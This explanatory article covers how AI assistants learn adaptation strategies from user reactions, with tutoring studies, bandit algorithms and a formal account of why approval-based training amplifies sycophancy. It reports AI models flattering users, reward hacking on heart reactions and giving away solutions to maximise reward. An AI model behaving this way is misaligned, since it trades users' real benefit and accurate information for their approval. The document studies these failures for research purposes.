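# Learning how to adapt to users from their reactions: flattery, engagement and unstable learning

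## Adaptation strategies, user reactions and the difference between satisfaction and benefit

An AI assistant built on a large language model can respond to the same request in many ways. It can be brief or thorough, warm or blunt, and it can act at once or ask questions first. An adaptation strategy is a way of fitting this behaviour to a user. Developers can choose the strategy by hand or have the assistant learn it from what users do after each response. Learning from reactions is attractive because users react anyway and their judgement directly shapes the assistant's behaviour. But it also reinforces whatever makes people react well, which is sometimes bad for them, and the reactions provide only limited, noisy evidence.

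When a student stuck on an algebra problem asks a tutoring assistant for help, the assistant can give her the answer, give her a hint or ask about her own attempt. It then sees how she reacts, but not how she does on a later exam. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes how a student struggles with too little help but learns nothing with too much, because the tutor did the work. Language models lean heavily toward giving too much help. In the tutoring conversations studied in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), more than half of the model's responses gave a complete solution, while prompts, hints and minimal replies together made up less than 5%.

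### The learning loop

Each pass through the loop starts from a situation, which consists of the problem, the conversation so far and the student's latest message. The tutor's policy is the rule that picks an action in that situation, usually with some randomness, and π(a | x) is the probability of action a in situation x. *DICE* (2026) sets up tutoring in this form and counts not intervening as one of the actions. The randomness matters because a tutor that always gives the answer never finds out how a hint would have worked.

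The language model then turns the chosen strategy into words. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on LLM tutors, distinguishes choosing a strategy from wording it and treats the choice as more important, because a response can sound helpful and still be the wrong intervention.

The user then reacts, and a human-written rule converts the reaction into a reward, the number that the system learns to make as large as possible. "Thanks, got it" might count as 1, a complaint as −1 and silence as 0. An update then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the tutor starts with a probability of one third for each strategy, gives the answer and is thanked. The update might move the probabilities to 0.40 for answers and 0.30 each for hints and questions, so the next stuck student is a little more likely to get an answer.

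The tutor never learns what the first student would have done with a hint. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this limited feedback as the central difficulty: the learner gets feedback only on the action it took, and only as one number for the whole response, even when that response combined several choices. Learners built for this setting are called contextual bandits, which *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) places among the simpler forms of learning by trial and error.

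Live reactions are slow to collect, so developers often replace them with a reward model, which is trained to predict the reward a response would get. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one at Meta to estimate the probability that a user would react to a response with a heart, then trained the assistant to score well on that estimate. Any errors in the estimate therefore become part of the assistant's training target.

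The age of the data matters too. On-policy data comes from the same version of the policy that is being updated, while older data comes from an earlier version of the tutor that may have behaved differently. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one tutor that explains and demonstrates and another that asks questions, a setup very close to the running example. A second language model played a student with a hidden preference for one style, and its replies served as the feedback. In each cycle, the current tutors held new conversations and trained on them. Since a cycle could include several updates, the data was strictly on-policy only for the first.

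Their update also shows that a reaction need not be reduced to a single number. A frozen copy of the original model is given the student's reply and indicates, word by word, what it would now make more likely in the tutor's response. A yes-or-no gate leaves out of the update any response that the student accepted.

### Explicit and implicit reactions

Explicit reactions are ratings that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, or a choice between two answers. Their meaning is fairly clear, but users give few of them. At Meta, users put a heart on about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Users rarely put a heart on a correct refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave valid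 refusals lower scores.

Users give more feedback when asked at the right moment. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from a programming course at Berkeley where students could rate the AI tutor's feedback after each failed attempt. Students rated the feedback for about 38% of submissions. That is a good rate, but the ratings may not reflect what students thought of the feedback on the rest. Asking users to choose between two answers has a different limitation, because it shows which one they prefer but not whether either was good.

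Implicit reactions are those that developers infer from behaviour, such as a follow-up message, an edit that the user keeps or a visit the next day. They are plentiful but ambiguous. Niousha and colleagues compared each student's code before and after a tutor's feedback, and used a language model to judge which sentences had influenced the edit and whether the student had applied them correctly. On the fourth assignment, an average of 86% of the sentences from the newer of two tutors influenced edits, against 74% for the older one. Yet students applied the newer tutor's advice correctly slightly less often, 56% against 60%. The comparison between the tutors is loose because they ran in different years with different students, but the study does distinguish between influencing an edit and being applied correctly, which a log of "accepted suggestions" would not.

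Message counts can mislead even more. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 programming students to four versions of a chatbot. One version answered only with questions and could not see the problem or the student's code. Its users averaged 11.1 messages per problem, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 in the other three groups. A system that learns from reactions and treats messages as a sign of interest would have ranked this version first, but the students were probably working harder to get help. Twenty of the 132 students also used another chatbot, which the researchers learned by asking them because the tutor's logs could not show it.

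The wording of a follow-up is a limited guide to whether the last response worked, because a new request may mean that the response failed or that it succeeded and the user has moved on. *UXBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can tell from a conversation if the user would be satisfied. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 50.3% of the dissatisfied cases, and 61.5% when given more room to reason. Return visits avoid the problem of interpretation but raise a worse one, since they come late and depend on much besides any single response. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

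### Where the learning can take place

One option is to train a small selector outside the language model and leave the model unchanged. Jin and colleagues built a selector that chooses how much of the conversation to use, whether to verify or ask for missing information, and whether to answer directly, concisely or with guidance. Their main experiment allows 18 combinations of these choices. The selector passes its choice to the model as an instruction, so it works even with a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible. However, it cannot discover strategies beyond those it is given.

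Using user reactions to train the weights of one shared model, the numbers that determine its output, removes that limit. Meta did this with heart reactions. Each user's reactions then affect how the model behaves for every other user, and the model can develop habits that no developer intended, including unwelcome ones.

The remaining option is to keep a separate component for each user. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal state for its initial response with its state for the response after feedback. It averages the difference over a person's sessions and adds the result when the model answers that person's next query. Averaging helps because any one correction may concern only the task at hand, while a correction that keeps recurring probably reflects the person. With separate components, one user's preference for blunt answers doesn't affect the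 answers others get. However, each component has few reactions to learn from, since they all come from one person. These options can overlap. For example, the selector of Jin and colleagues is also kept separately for each user.

An assistant that only reads a stored profile is not learning from the user's reactions. If the profile says "prefers short answers", the model will keep giving short answers even after the user has complained three times about missing detail. Jin and colleagues object to rules in prompts for the same reason: later reactions never revise them. A profile can become part of a learning system if something revises it. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) proposes a loop that infers preferences from ordinary conversation, uses them to predict behaviour and refines the profile based on those predictions.

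Adapting within a conversation is also distinct from learning how to adapt. After training, Shen and colleagues froze their tutors and the component that chooses between them, so the policy did not change during a lesson. The system could still switch style on the next turn when a simulated student changed preference mid-lesson and asked for a real question instead of more facts. The simulated students raised no objection in 76.7% of their replies, close to the 79.2% for a system that knew of the change in advance.

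### Satisfaction, engagement and benefit

Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with a response, as shown by ratings or by behaviour soon afterwards. Engagement is how much and how often a person uses a product. Benefit is how much the response serves the user's interests, including effects the user notices late or never. A tutor is meant to benefit the user, but it observes satisfaction and engagement rather than benefit.

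Satisfaction and benefit often agree. In the trial by Eastwood and colleagues, one chatbot saw all of the students' work but answered only with questions. Students rated it lowest for help with completing the tasks, at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the others. The students who used it also did worst when asked to explain a bug afterwards. Only 48% showed full comprehension, compared with 67% of those whose chatbot had the same information but answered directly. This difference in comprehension was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint of agreement, though a plausible one. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervising an AI reported that its questions were sound teaching but sometimes continued after the student had lost patience. Students who give up stop learning, so their irritation is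 useful information.

In other cases, users' satisfaction doesn't match how much they benefit. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave each of 85 students and recent graduates one of four chatbots. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of a concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their graded explanations averaged 1.90 out of 3. This was the lowest of the four groups, though the differences between groups on this task could have been chance. The differences were clearer on a harder logic puzzle, where the standard group scored 1.40 out of 4 and the group whose chatbot gave guided hints scored more than one standard deviation higher. Rewarding a tutor for users' feeling of having understood would have done little to change how it taught.

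The best-known demonstration is a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Students who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower in the exam, which they took without it. A version with safeguards, which gave hints, largely avoided the loss. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the students with the plain chatbot believed they had learned as much as their peers.

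In that trial, from autumn 2023, the plain chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, so copied mistakes may explain part of the harm, though they are unlikely to explain all of it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments, published by Liu and colleagues in 2026, in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but then reduced persistence and performance on later tasks without AI.

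Surveys suggest that these students did not get what they wanted. Of the 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% said they wanted a tutor to provide the correct answer directly. The Turkish students mostly asked for exactly that when they were working on a problem with a chatbot. The groups are different, but people often endorse one thing on reflection and reward another in the moment.

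Engagement is less closely tied to benefit than satisfaction is. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on AI help with gratitude writing, engagement was more consistently related to people's experience of the interface than to changes in their well-being. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards long-term well-being, points out that a model can be safe and broadly aligned while its training favours short-term engagement.

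### The wrong target and the unstable update

A learner rewarded for user satisfaction or engagement will pursue it regardless of the consequences. This can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing or praising when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The tutor that calls a broken proof "a great start" and moves on is sycophantic. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was sycophantic on a far larger scale. Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A cruder form appeared when Han and colleagues optimized a model too strongly for heart reactions, and it began closing its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

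Measuring benefit directly is the obvious remedy, and it helps less than it should. Earlier AI tutors earned reward when a simulated student solved the practice problem after the lesson, with the tutor's words still in view. The easiest way to earn it was to state the answer. Macina and colleagues instead test the simulated student on a new variant of the problem and hide everything the tutor wrote. For a student who improves, the gain is

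(p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre),

where p_pre and p_post are the shares of attempts that succeed before and after the lesson. A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25.

Under this test, giving away the solution no longer raises the tutor's reward. A tutor trained on the gain alone still did so in 61% of conversations, because it didn't lower the reward either. Adding two pass-or-fail conditions, that the tutor say nothing false and not give the solution away, reduced the figure to 31% with almost the same gain (0.25 against 0.23). The comparison rests on one small model and one training run for each version. A trained tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently. This is harder to fix because the value of such requests appears over many problems, and the reward covered only one.

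The other problem is that policies that learn from user reactions can drift or swing back and forth, even with a perfect target. Suppose that 0.10% of the tutor's direct answers receive a heart and 0.12% of its questions do, rates close to those at Meta. After 10,000 responses of each kind, the expected counts are 10 and 12 hearts, and the worse strategy will get more hearts by chance about three times in ten. An update based on those counts would then make the tutor ask fewer questions, so it would collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake. Students' preferences also change, and a class that wants answers the night before a deadline may welcome questions a week later.

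More data makes updates more stable but doesn't correct a wrong target. With a million heart reactions to learn from, the tutor would only become more reliable at getting heart reactions. Even a perfect measure of learning could push the policy in opposite directions from one week to the next if each update used only ten students.

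## Algorithms that learn which adaptation strategy suits a user

After seeing a few of a student's reactions, a tutoring system can exploit what it has learned by using the strategy that has worked best so far, or explore by trying another that might work better. If it explores too little, it can get stuck with a strategy that did well early on by luck, while exploring too much means giving students strategies that the evidence already suggests are worse. Bandit algorithms are rules for balancing the two, and several recent systems use them to learn how to adapt to individual users.

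### Contextual bandits and regret

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a description of the user and the available actions, picks an action, and receives a reward for that action alone. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them learns what a machine pays only by playing it. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to choosing which story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. The actions were articles, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

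Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best action from the start. Over T rounds it is

R(T) = E[Σ r(t, a*ₜ)] − E[Σ r(t, aₜ)],

where aₜ is the action the learner picks in round t, a*ₜ is the action with the highest expected payoff for that user, and r is the payoff. Suppose students thank the tutor for 70% of hints and 50% of direct answers. A tutor that always gives the answer loses 0.2 thanks per question on average, so its regret is 20 after 100 questions and 200 after 1,000. A good learner also makes mistakes, but it makes them less and less often, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of questions. If regret grows with the square root of T, for instance, a hundred times as many questions bring only ten times as much regret.

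The simplest way to explore is to pick a strategy at random a fixed share of the time. With two strategies and a share of 10%, the tutor would keep using the worse one for 5% of questions, even after thousands of reactions had shown which was better. Upper-confidence-bound methods instead add a margin to each action's estimated payoff and pick the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, so a strategy with few trials can be picked even if its estimated payoff is lower. LinUCB, a version developed by Li and colleagues, estimates payoffs from features of the user and the article, so one reader's click also informs the choice for similar readers. On a log of more than 33 million events, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored those features. Its advantage was larger when data was scarcer, which is the usual situation for an assistant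 learning about one person.

Learning to choose a conversational strategy has a separate origin in telephone systems. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, built NJFun, an early spoken dialogue system that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. In 42 situations it chose between an open question and a more specific one, or between confirming the caller's words and moving on. During training, it chose at random over 311 calls. The reward was 1 if the system looked up exactly what the caller's assigned task required, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy opened with a broad question, usually asked a narrower one if it had to ask again, and mostly confirmed when speech recognition was uncertain. New callers completed 64% of tasks, compared with 52% in training, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical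 significance. *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024) describes robots that use similar methods to adapt their help to the user, including a Nao robot that adapted to people's task performance and engagement.

NJFun planned over the whole call, because an open question at the start affects what the system must ask later. Bandits rely on immediate feedback instead, which requires less computation, as Chen and colleagues note. But a standard bandit doesn't account for how its current answer affects what the user asks later. This is a serious omission for a tutor, since a student who receives a full solution today may need another one tomorrow.

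### Thompson sampling by hand

Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers that reflect how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose an assistant can answer briefly or in detail, and the user either likes or dislikes each answer. For each style, the learner represents its uncertainty about the chance of a like with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters. It starts from Beta(1,1), which is flat, so every chance is equally plausible. Each like adds 1 to the first parameter, and each dislike adds 1 to the second. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

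| Strategy | Reactions so far | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 likes, 1 dislike | Beta(4,2) | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Detailed | 1 like, 2 dislikes | Beta(2,3) | 2/5 = 0.40 |

For the next request, the learner draws one number from each curve and uses the strategy with the higher draw. If it draws 0.71 for brief and 0.35 for detailed, the assistant gives a brief answer. But both curves are wide after so few reactions, so the learner could easily draw 0.52 for brief and 0.58 for detailed, and the assistant would then answer in detail. The draw for detailed is higher one time in six. A rule that always took the higher mean would not try detailed again unless brief answers began to fail, even though one more like would raise the mean for detailed from 0.40 to 0.50.

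If the user then likes the detailed answer, its curve becomes Beta(3,3) and the chance of another one on the next request rises to 26%. If the user dislikes it, the curve becomes Beta(2,4) and the chance falls to 10%. With ten times as many reactions in the original proportions, the chance would be well under one in a thousand. Exploration therefore fades without a preset schedule. However, the method assumes that the user's taste stays the same, so a user who came to prefer detail after those 70 reactions would wait a long time to get it.

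### FABLE: joint strategies and stated preferences

Real assistants have many more than two strategies, and a separate count for every combination would gather data slowly. Jin and colleagues address this problem with FABLE, a small selector outside the language model. Its full catalogue has 180 joint actions, each combining one of five ways of using memory, one of six ways of gathering information (such as searching the web or asking the user), and one of six response styles.

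FABLE first summarises the request as a task type and four numbers between 0 and 1, for risk, ambiguity, the need for memory and the need for outside information. Before the draw, it removes every action that the rules forbid, such as using memory when the user has turned it off or making a booking without the required confirmation. Penalising these actions heavily would be less safe, because an optimistic random draw could outweigh the penalty. The filter also limits what FABLE can learn, because a user who always keeps memory off provides no evidence about which use of memory they would like.

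Each remaining action has an expected feedback of

b(c, a) − λ · cost(c, a) + φ(c, a)ᵀθ.

Developers fix the default score b and the cost in advance, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The last term, the personal residual, measures how far this user departs from the defaults. φ(c, a) lists the features of action a in situation c, and θ holds the user's weight on each feature. In one specification, when a request is risky, confirming first has a default score of +0.20 and a cost of 0.08, while answering directly has a default score of −0.12 and no cost. With λ = 1 and all else equal, confirming first scores 0.24 higher. FABLE will usually answer directly only if the user's residual favours direct answers by more than that.

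Suppose a random draw leads FABLE to answer directly anyway, and the feedback is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the other terms are zero, the defaults predicted −0.12, so FABLE treats the difference of 0.62 as new information about the user. It uses this difference to update the weights on direct answers in general, on direct answers to risky requests, and on the pairing of direct answers with the memory and information settings it used. Feedback on one combination therefore affects others. If a user dislikes one clarifying question, FABLE becomes less likely to choose any action that includes one, even actions the user has never experienced. The sampling works as in the Beta example, except that FABLE draws a whole set of weights from a Gaussian distribution.

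Users can also state preferences at the start, and FABLE treats each statement as if it were an earlier reaction with limited influence. For example, a single weight for concise answers starts at 0 with a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 1. A stated preference for concise answers might add an observation of +1, also with precision 1, which moves the estimate to 0.5. If each real reaction has precision 1 too, two residuals of −0.5 bring the estimate back to 0, and four bring it to −0.17, so the user's behaviour has overruled the stated preference. An optional rule sets when the agent writes a learned preference into its lasting memory.

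Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, FABLE's regret over n interactions grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. The proof assumes that expected feedback follows the formula above with fixed weights, that the noise averages out to zero and is rarely extreme, and that the set of permitted actions is settled before each choice. Regret compares each choice with the best permitted action in the situation that actually arose. If an answer makes a user more dependent on the assistant and so changes what they ask next, regret doesn't include that effect.

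The guarantee is also weak for any one person. With ten task types, the full catalogue has 254 weights, and 254^(3/2) is about 4,000. Since expected feedback lies between −1 and 1, regret after n interactions can never exceed 2n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem improves on that limit only after about four million interactions. Methods often perform far better than their worst-case bounds, so this bound is useful mainly as a check that the method eventually learns.

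The main evidence on performance comes from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. Jin and colleagues tested FABLE with two synthetic profiles, one that prefers concise answers with the outcome first and one that prefers explanation without excessive length. In each of four domains, FABLE learned from 20 tasks, which the two profiles shared, and then attempted 20 new tasks with learning switched off. The feedback came from a formula that weighted task success at 0.75 and "alignment", a score for how well the answer's length fitted the profile, at 0.25, and subtracted a small penalty.

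| Version | Reward | Alignment | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without FABLE | 0.563 | 0.435 | 0.608 |
| Defaults and costs only | 0.558 | 0.463 | 0.596 |
| FABLE without stated preferences | 0.569 | 0.553 | 0.583 |
| FABLE that never learns from reactions | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.625 |
| Full FABLE | 0.640 | 0.717 | 0.625 |

Compared with the agent alone, full FABLE raised reward by 0.077 and alignment by 0.281, and both gains were statistically significant. Task success rose by 0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to 0.079, which is consistent with no gain. Alignment makes up a quarter of the reward, so most of the gain in reward (0.070 of 0.077) came from fitting the preferred length.

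Little of that came from learning. The version that used stated preferences but never updated from reactions already reached 0.693, and learning added only 0.024. Reactions were still informative, because without stated preferences the learner improved on the defaults, from 0.463 to 0.553. But feedback from about ten tasks per profile helped much less than being told the preference. The stated preferences were also accurate, so the test offers little evidence about how well FABLE corrects mistaken ones, and correcting them is the main reason to make preferences revisable.

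In a second experiment, on mathematics problems with one simulated user, updating from feedback raised the reward from 0.235 to 0.366, but the match with the user's preferences fell from 0.779 to 0.711. The reward included a penalty for more elaborate answers, and a version without that penalty achieved a match of 0.784. Simply giving the language model the user's full profile produced a slightly better match, at 0.795.

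### Learning from a choice between two answers

Different users may mean different things by a rating of 0.5. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) avoid ratings by having the tutor show two answers and the student choose one. Algorithms that learn from such choices are called dueling bandits, or contextual dueling bandits when the best option depends on the situation.

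To turn choices into estimates, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a utility u and sets

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so a choice can't show whether either answer was good.

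Because the student sees both answers, Puech and colleagues calculate regret by adding up how far each answer's utility falls short of the best available. If three styles have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for a student, showing the best and the worst gives a regret of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Even a tutor that knew the student perfectly would have to show two different styles, which gives a regret of at least 0.1. Subtracting this unavoidable regret leaves an excess regret of 0.3.

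Their benchmark, TutorDuel, contains questions with answers in six teaching styles: a rigorous prover, a tutor who works through examples, a Socratic guide, one who uses intuition and analogy, a concise cheat sheet, and a patient step-by-step coach. A language model plays the students from written profiles that the learner never sees. In each main evaluation, 350 students arrive one after another. Each asks 24 questions and makes one choice per question.

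Twenty-four choices give limited information about a student's preferences, so CODuel, the algorithm that Puech and colleagues propose, also learns from earlier students. It estimates from completed sessions how preferences vary across students and uses that distribution as its prior for each new student. After every choice, it updates its estimate and picks the next pair. Part of the prior stays broad to allow for students unlike any earlier ones. Because data from earlier students can also mislead, CODuel uses the shared prior only after at least eight sessions, and only while that prior predicts past students' choices better than a learner that treats each student separately.

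On three groups of new students with new topics, CODuel reduced excess regret by 48%, 44% and 46% compared with showing random pairs. The best competing methods reduced it by 33%, 38% and 38%. A version of CODuel that learned about each student from scratch reduced it by 30%, 27% and 28%, so learning from other students accounted for much of the advantage. This benefit grew over time. CODuel's excess regret was 14% to 16% lower than that version's in the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% lower in the last quarter.

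Sharing information between students can also do harm. Two competing methods that learn the average student's preferences and start everyone from there removed only 23% of excess regret in the first group, less than learning about each student separately. In a simulated population with no preferences in common, CODuel had 13% more excess regret than separate learning when it ran without its check on the shared prior, and about the same amount with the check. There is still plenty of room for improvement, since someone who knew each student's preferences in advance could remove 66% to 76% of excess regret by showing each student one well-chosen pair of styles throughout.

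All of these results depend on whether the language model chooses as the described students would. To check this, two of the authors independently judged 204 of the comparisons, seeing the same profile, question and answers as the model. The model agreed with one author 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The difference could be chance, so the model probably did about as well as a second human reader. Its confidence was informative but imperfect. The authors chose the answer it rated most likely 85% of the time when it was most confident, but only 66% of the time when it gave that answer a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.80.

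This check tests how the model interprets a profile. It is weak evidence of what real students would choose, because one of the two authors had written the profiles and neither was a student of the kind described. Puech and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with a second model as judge, and CODuel again came first, so the ranking doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But the two models agreed on 81.4% of the 204 comparisons, more often than the two authors did, and they may make the same mistakes about students.

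*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a dueling bandit to a much larger set of options, with 400 candidate personas for each user. A persona is a description of style and behaviour for the assistant to adopt, and the candidates come from the user's history. For each request, the persona with the highest estimated utility is the champion. To pick a challenger, the algorithm squares each candidate's estimated utility gap, divides it by the expected reduction in uncertainty, and takes the candidate with the lowest result. A candidate 0.2 behind the champion with an expected reduction of 0.1 scores 0.4. One that is 0.3 behind with an expected reduction of 0.45 scores 0.2, so it is chosen despite the larger gap because comparing it is expected to reduce uncertainty more. The algorithm also uses results from similar earlier requests.

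After ten comparisons per request, the personalised answer beat a plain one 83.6% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 79.3% for the best competing method. A language model with access to a reference answer made the choices in place of real users, few of whom would make ten choices before getting an answer.

### Regret against preference and against benefit

In TutorDuel, the utilities that define regret come from the same simulated choices that train the learner. Low regret therefore means that the tutor has found what the simulated student prefers. One profile used in development describes a student who has three midterms coming up and gets anxious when a tutor expects them to discover the answer. A tutor that stopped asking this student questions would score well on the benchmark, even if the student might have learned a lot from them.

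An algorithm that learns perfectly which response a student prefers can still choose the one that teaches much less. Suppose a student likes 80% of full solutions and 50% of hints, but a full solution raises their success rate on later problems by 5 percentage points and a hint raises it by 25. A tutor that always gives the full solution has no regret if the payoff is a like, but a regret of 20 percentage points each time if the payoff is learning. Puech and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither human satisfaction nor educational outcomes, and recommend that a deployed tutor combine preference feedback with measures of learning.

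These algorithms can learn from rewards other than approval. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) used bandits to choose exercises for seven- and eight-year-olds learning to decompose numbers by handling money. The reward was an estimate of learning progress, so the system proposed the activity on which a child was improving fastest. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a bandit to choose which of a user's past records to put in the prompt. The reward was higher when those records made a known reference answer more probable. Such a reward avoids favoring flattery directly, but it requires a good reference answer, which requests for advice seldom have.

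The choice of payoff already mattered in NJFun. Callers completed more tasks with the learned policy, but they didn't rate the system higher. Their average feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.18 in training and 0.11 with the learned policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewarding a learner for those ratings would have done little to favor the policy that helped callers complete more tasks.

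Even an accurate record of people's choices can be a poor guide to their preferences when they are still finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is learning by trial and error which options pay off. The robot sees which options the person picks but not how they turn out. Methods that treat the picks as noisy signs of a settled preference can fail here. A person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot benefits from picks that let it infer how earlier options turned out. Similarly, a student who has never followed a proof may still be learning whether proofs or analogies suit them, but FABLE and CODuel would both treat the student's choice between the two as evidence of a fixed preference.

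## Theory: why maximising approval can favour flattery and influence

An assistant can learn to flatter users, just as a tutor can learn to give full solutions, because people react well to it. Suppose users are right in 80% of cases, and the assistant can either always agree with them or correct them when they are wrong. Agreeing with a mistaken user has a benefit of −2, and every other response has a benefit of +1. With invented thumbs-up rates, the two strategies compare as follows.

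| Strategy | Thumbs-up, user right | Thumbs-up, user wrong | Average approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| Correct when needed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.0 |

A system that learns from approval picks the strategy with less than half the benefit, because more of the mistaken users approve of agreement than of correction. These users aren't especially vain, since four in ten of the mistaken ones approve of a correction.

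### How hard training pushes

Training seldom goes all the way to the highest-scoring strategy. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, such as the model before training. With a penalty of weight b, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − b · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

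Here r is the reward and π₀ is the reference policy. The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(a) and put the result into the objective, which becomes b log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*.

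In the example, a policy that starts at 50-50 ends with odds of e^(0.05/b) to 1 in favour of always agreeing. The probability of always agreeing is then 73% at b = 0.05 and more than 99% at b = 0.01. At b = 0.05, moving to 99% would raise approval by 0.025 from its starting level, which is less than the penalty of 0.033. Average benefit falls from 0.70 at the start to 0.56 with the heavier penalty (b = 0.05) and 0.40 with the lighter one (b = 0.01).

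A policy that can tell when the user is wrong shifts further towards agreement. When the user is wrong, agreement leads by 0.25 instead of 0.05, so even at b = 0.05 the policy goes from agreeing half the time to agreeing more than 99% of the time. The ability to spot mistakes, which a policy needs to correct users well, makes flattery more efficient here.

### Reward and behaviour

The same formula gives the effect of training on any behaviour, including one that nobody meant to reward. Let g measure the behaviour, for instance 1 if a response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that its average changes by

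E_π*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov(g, e^(r/b)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. When the penalty is heavy, e^(r/b) is close to 1 + r/b, and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/b. Flattery therefore increases at first if the flattering responses among those the model already gives tend to earn more reward.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is p(1−p) times the gap in average reward, where p is the share of responses that show the behaviour. In the 50-50 example this is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. At b = 1, the approximation correctly predicts a rise of 1.25 percentage points in the share for always agreeing. At b = 0.05 it predicts 75% against a true 73%, and at b = 0.01 it predicts an impossible 175%. It is therefore a good guide only to the initial direction of training. Because of the factor p(1−p), a model that shows a behaviour 1% of the time also drifts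 about 25 times more slowly than one that shows it half the time.

Training with a reward model built from people's choices between responses is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira and colleagues use g for agreement with a false belief that the user has revealed. Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses get higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Strong optimisation can reverse this, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high rewards. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while one correction in ten gets 5 and the rest get 0. Training then moves towards agreement under light optimisation (b = 10) and towards correction under strong optimisation (b = 1).

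If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how people choose between responses, the reward gap equals the average log-odds that they pick an agreeing response over a correcting one. Winning most comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee agreement a higher average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons but still has the lower average reward.

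People may choose agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. This matters a great deal for an assistant that learns from its users' reactions, because the user always does both.

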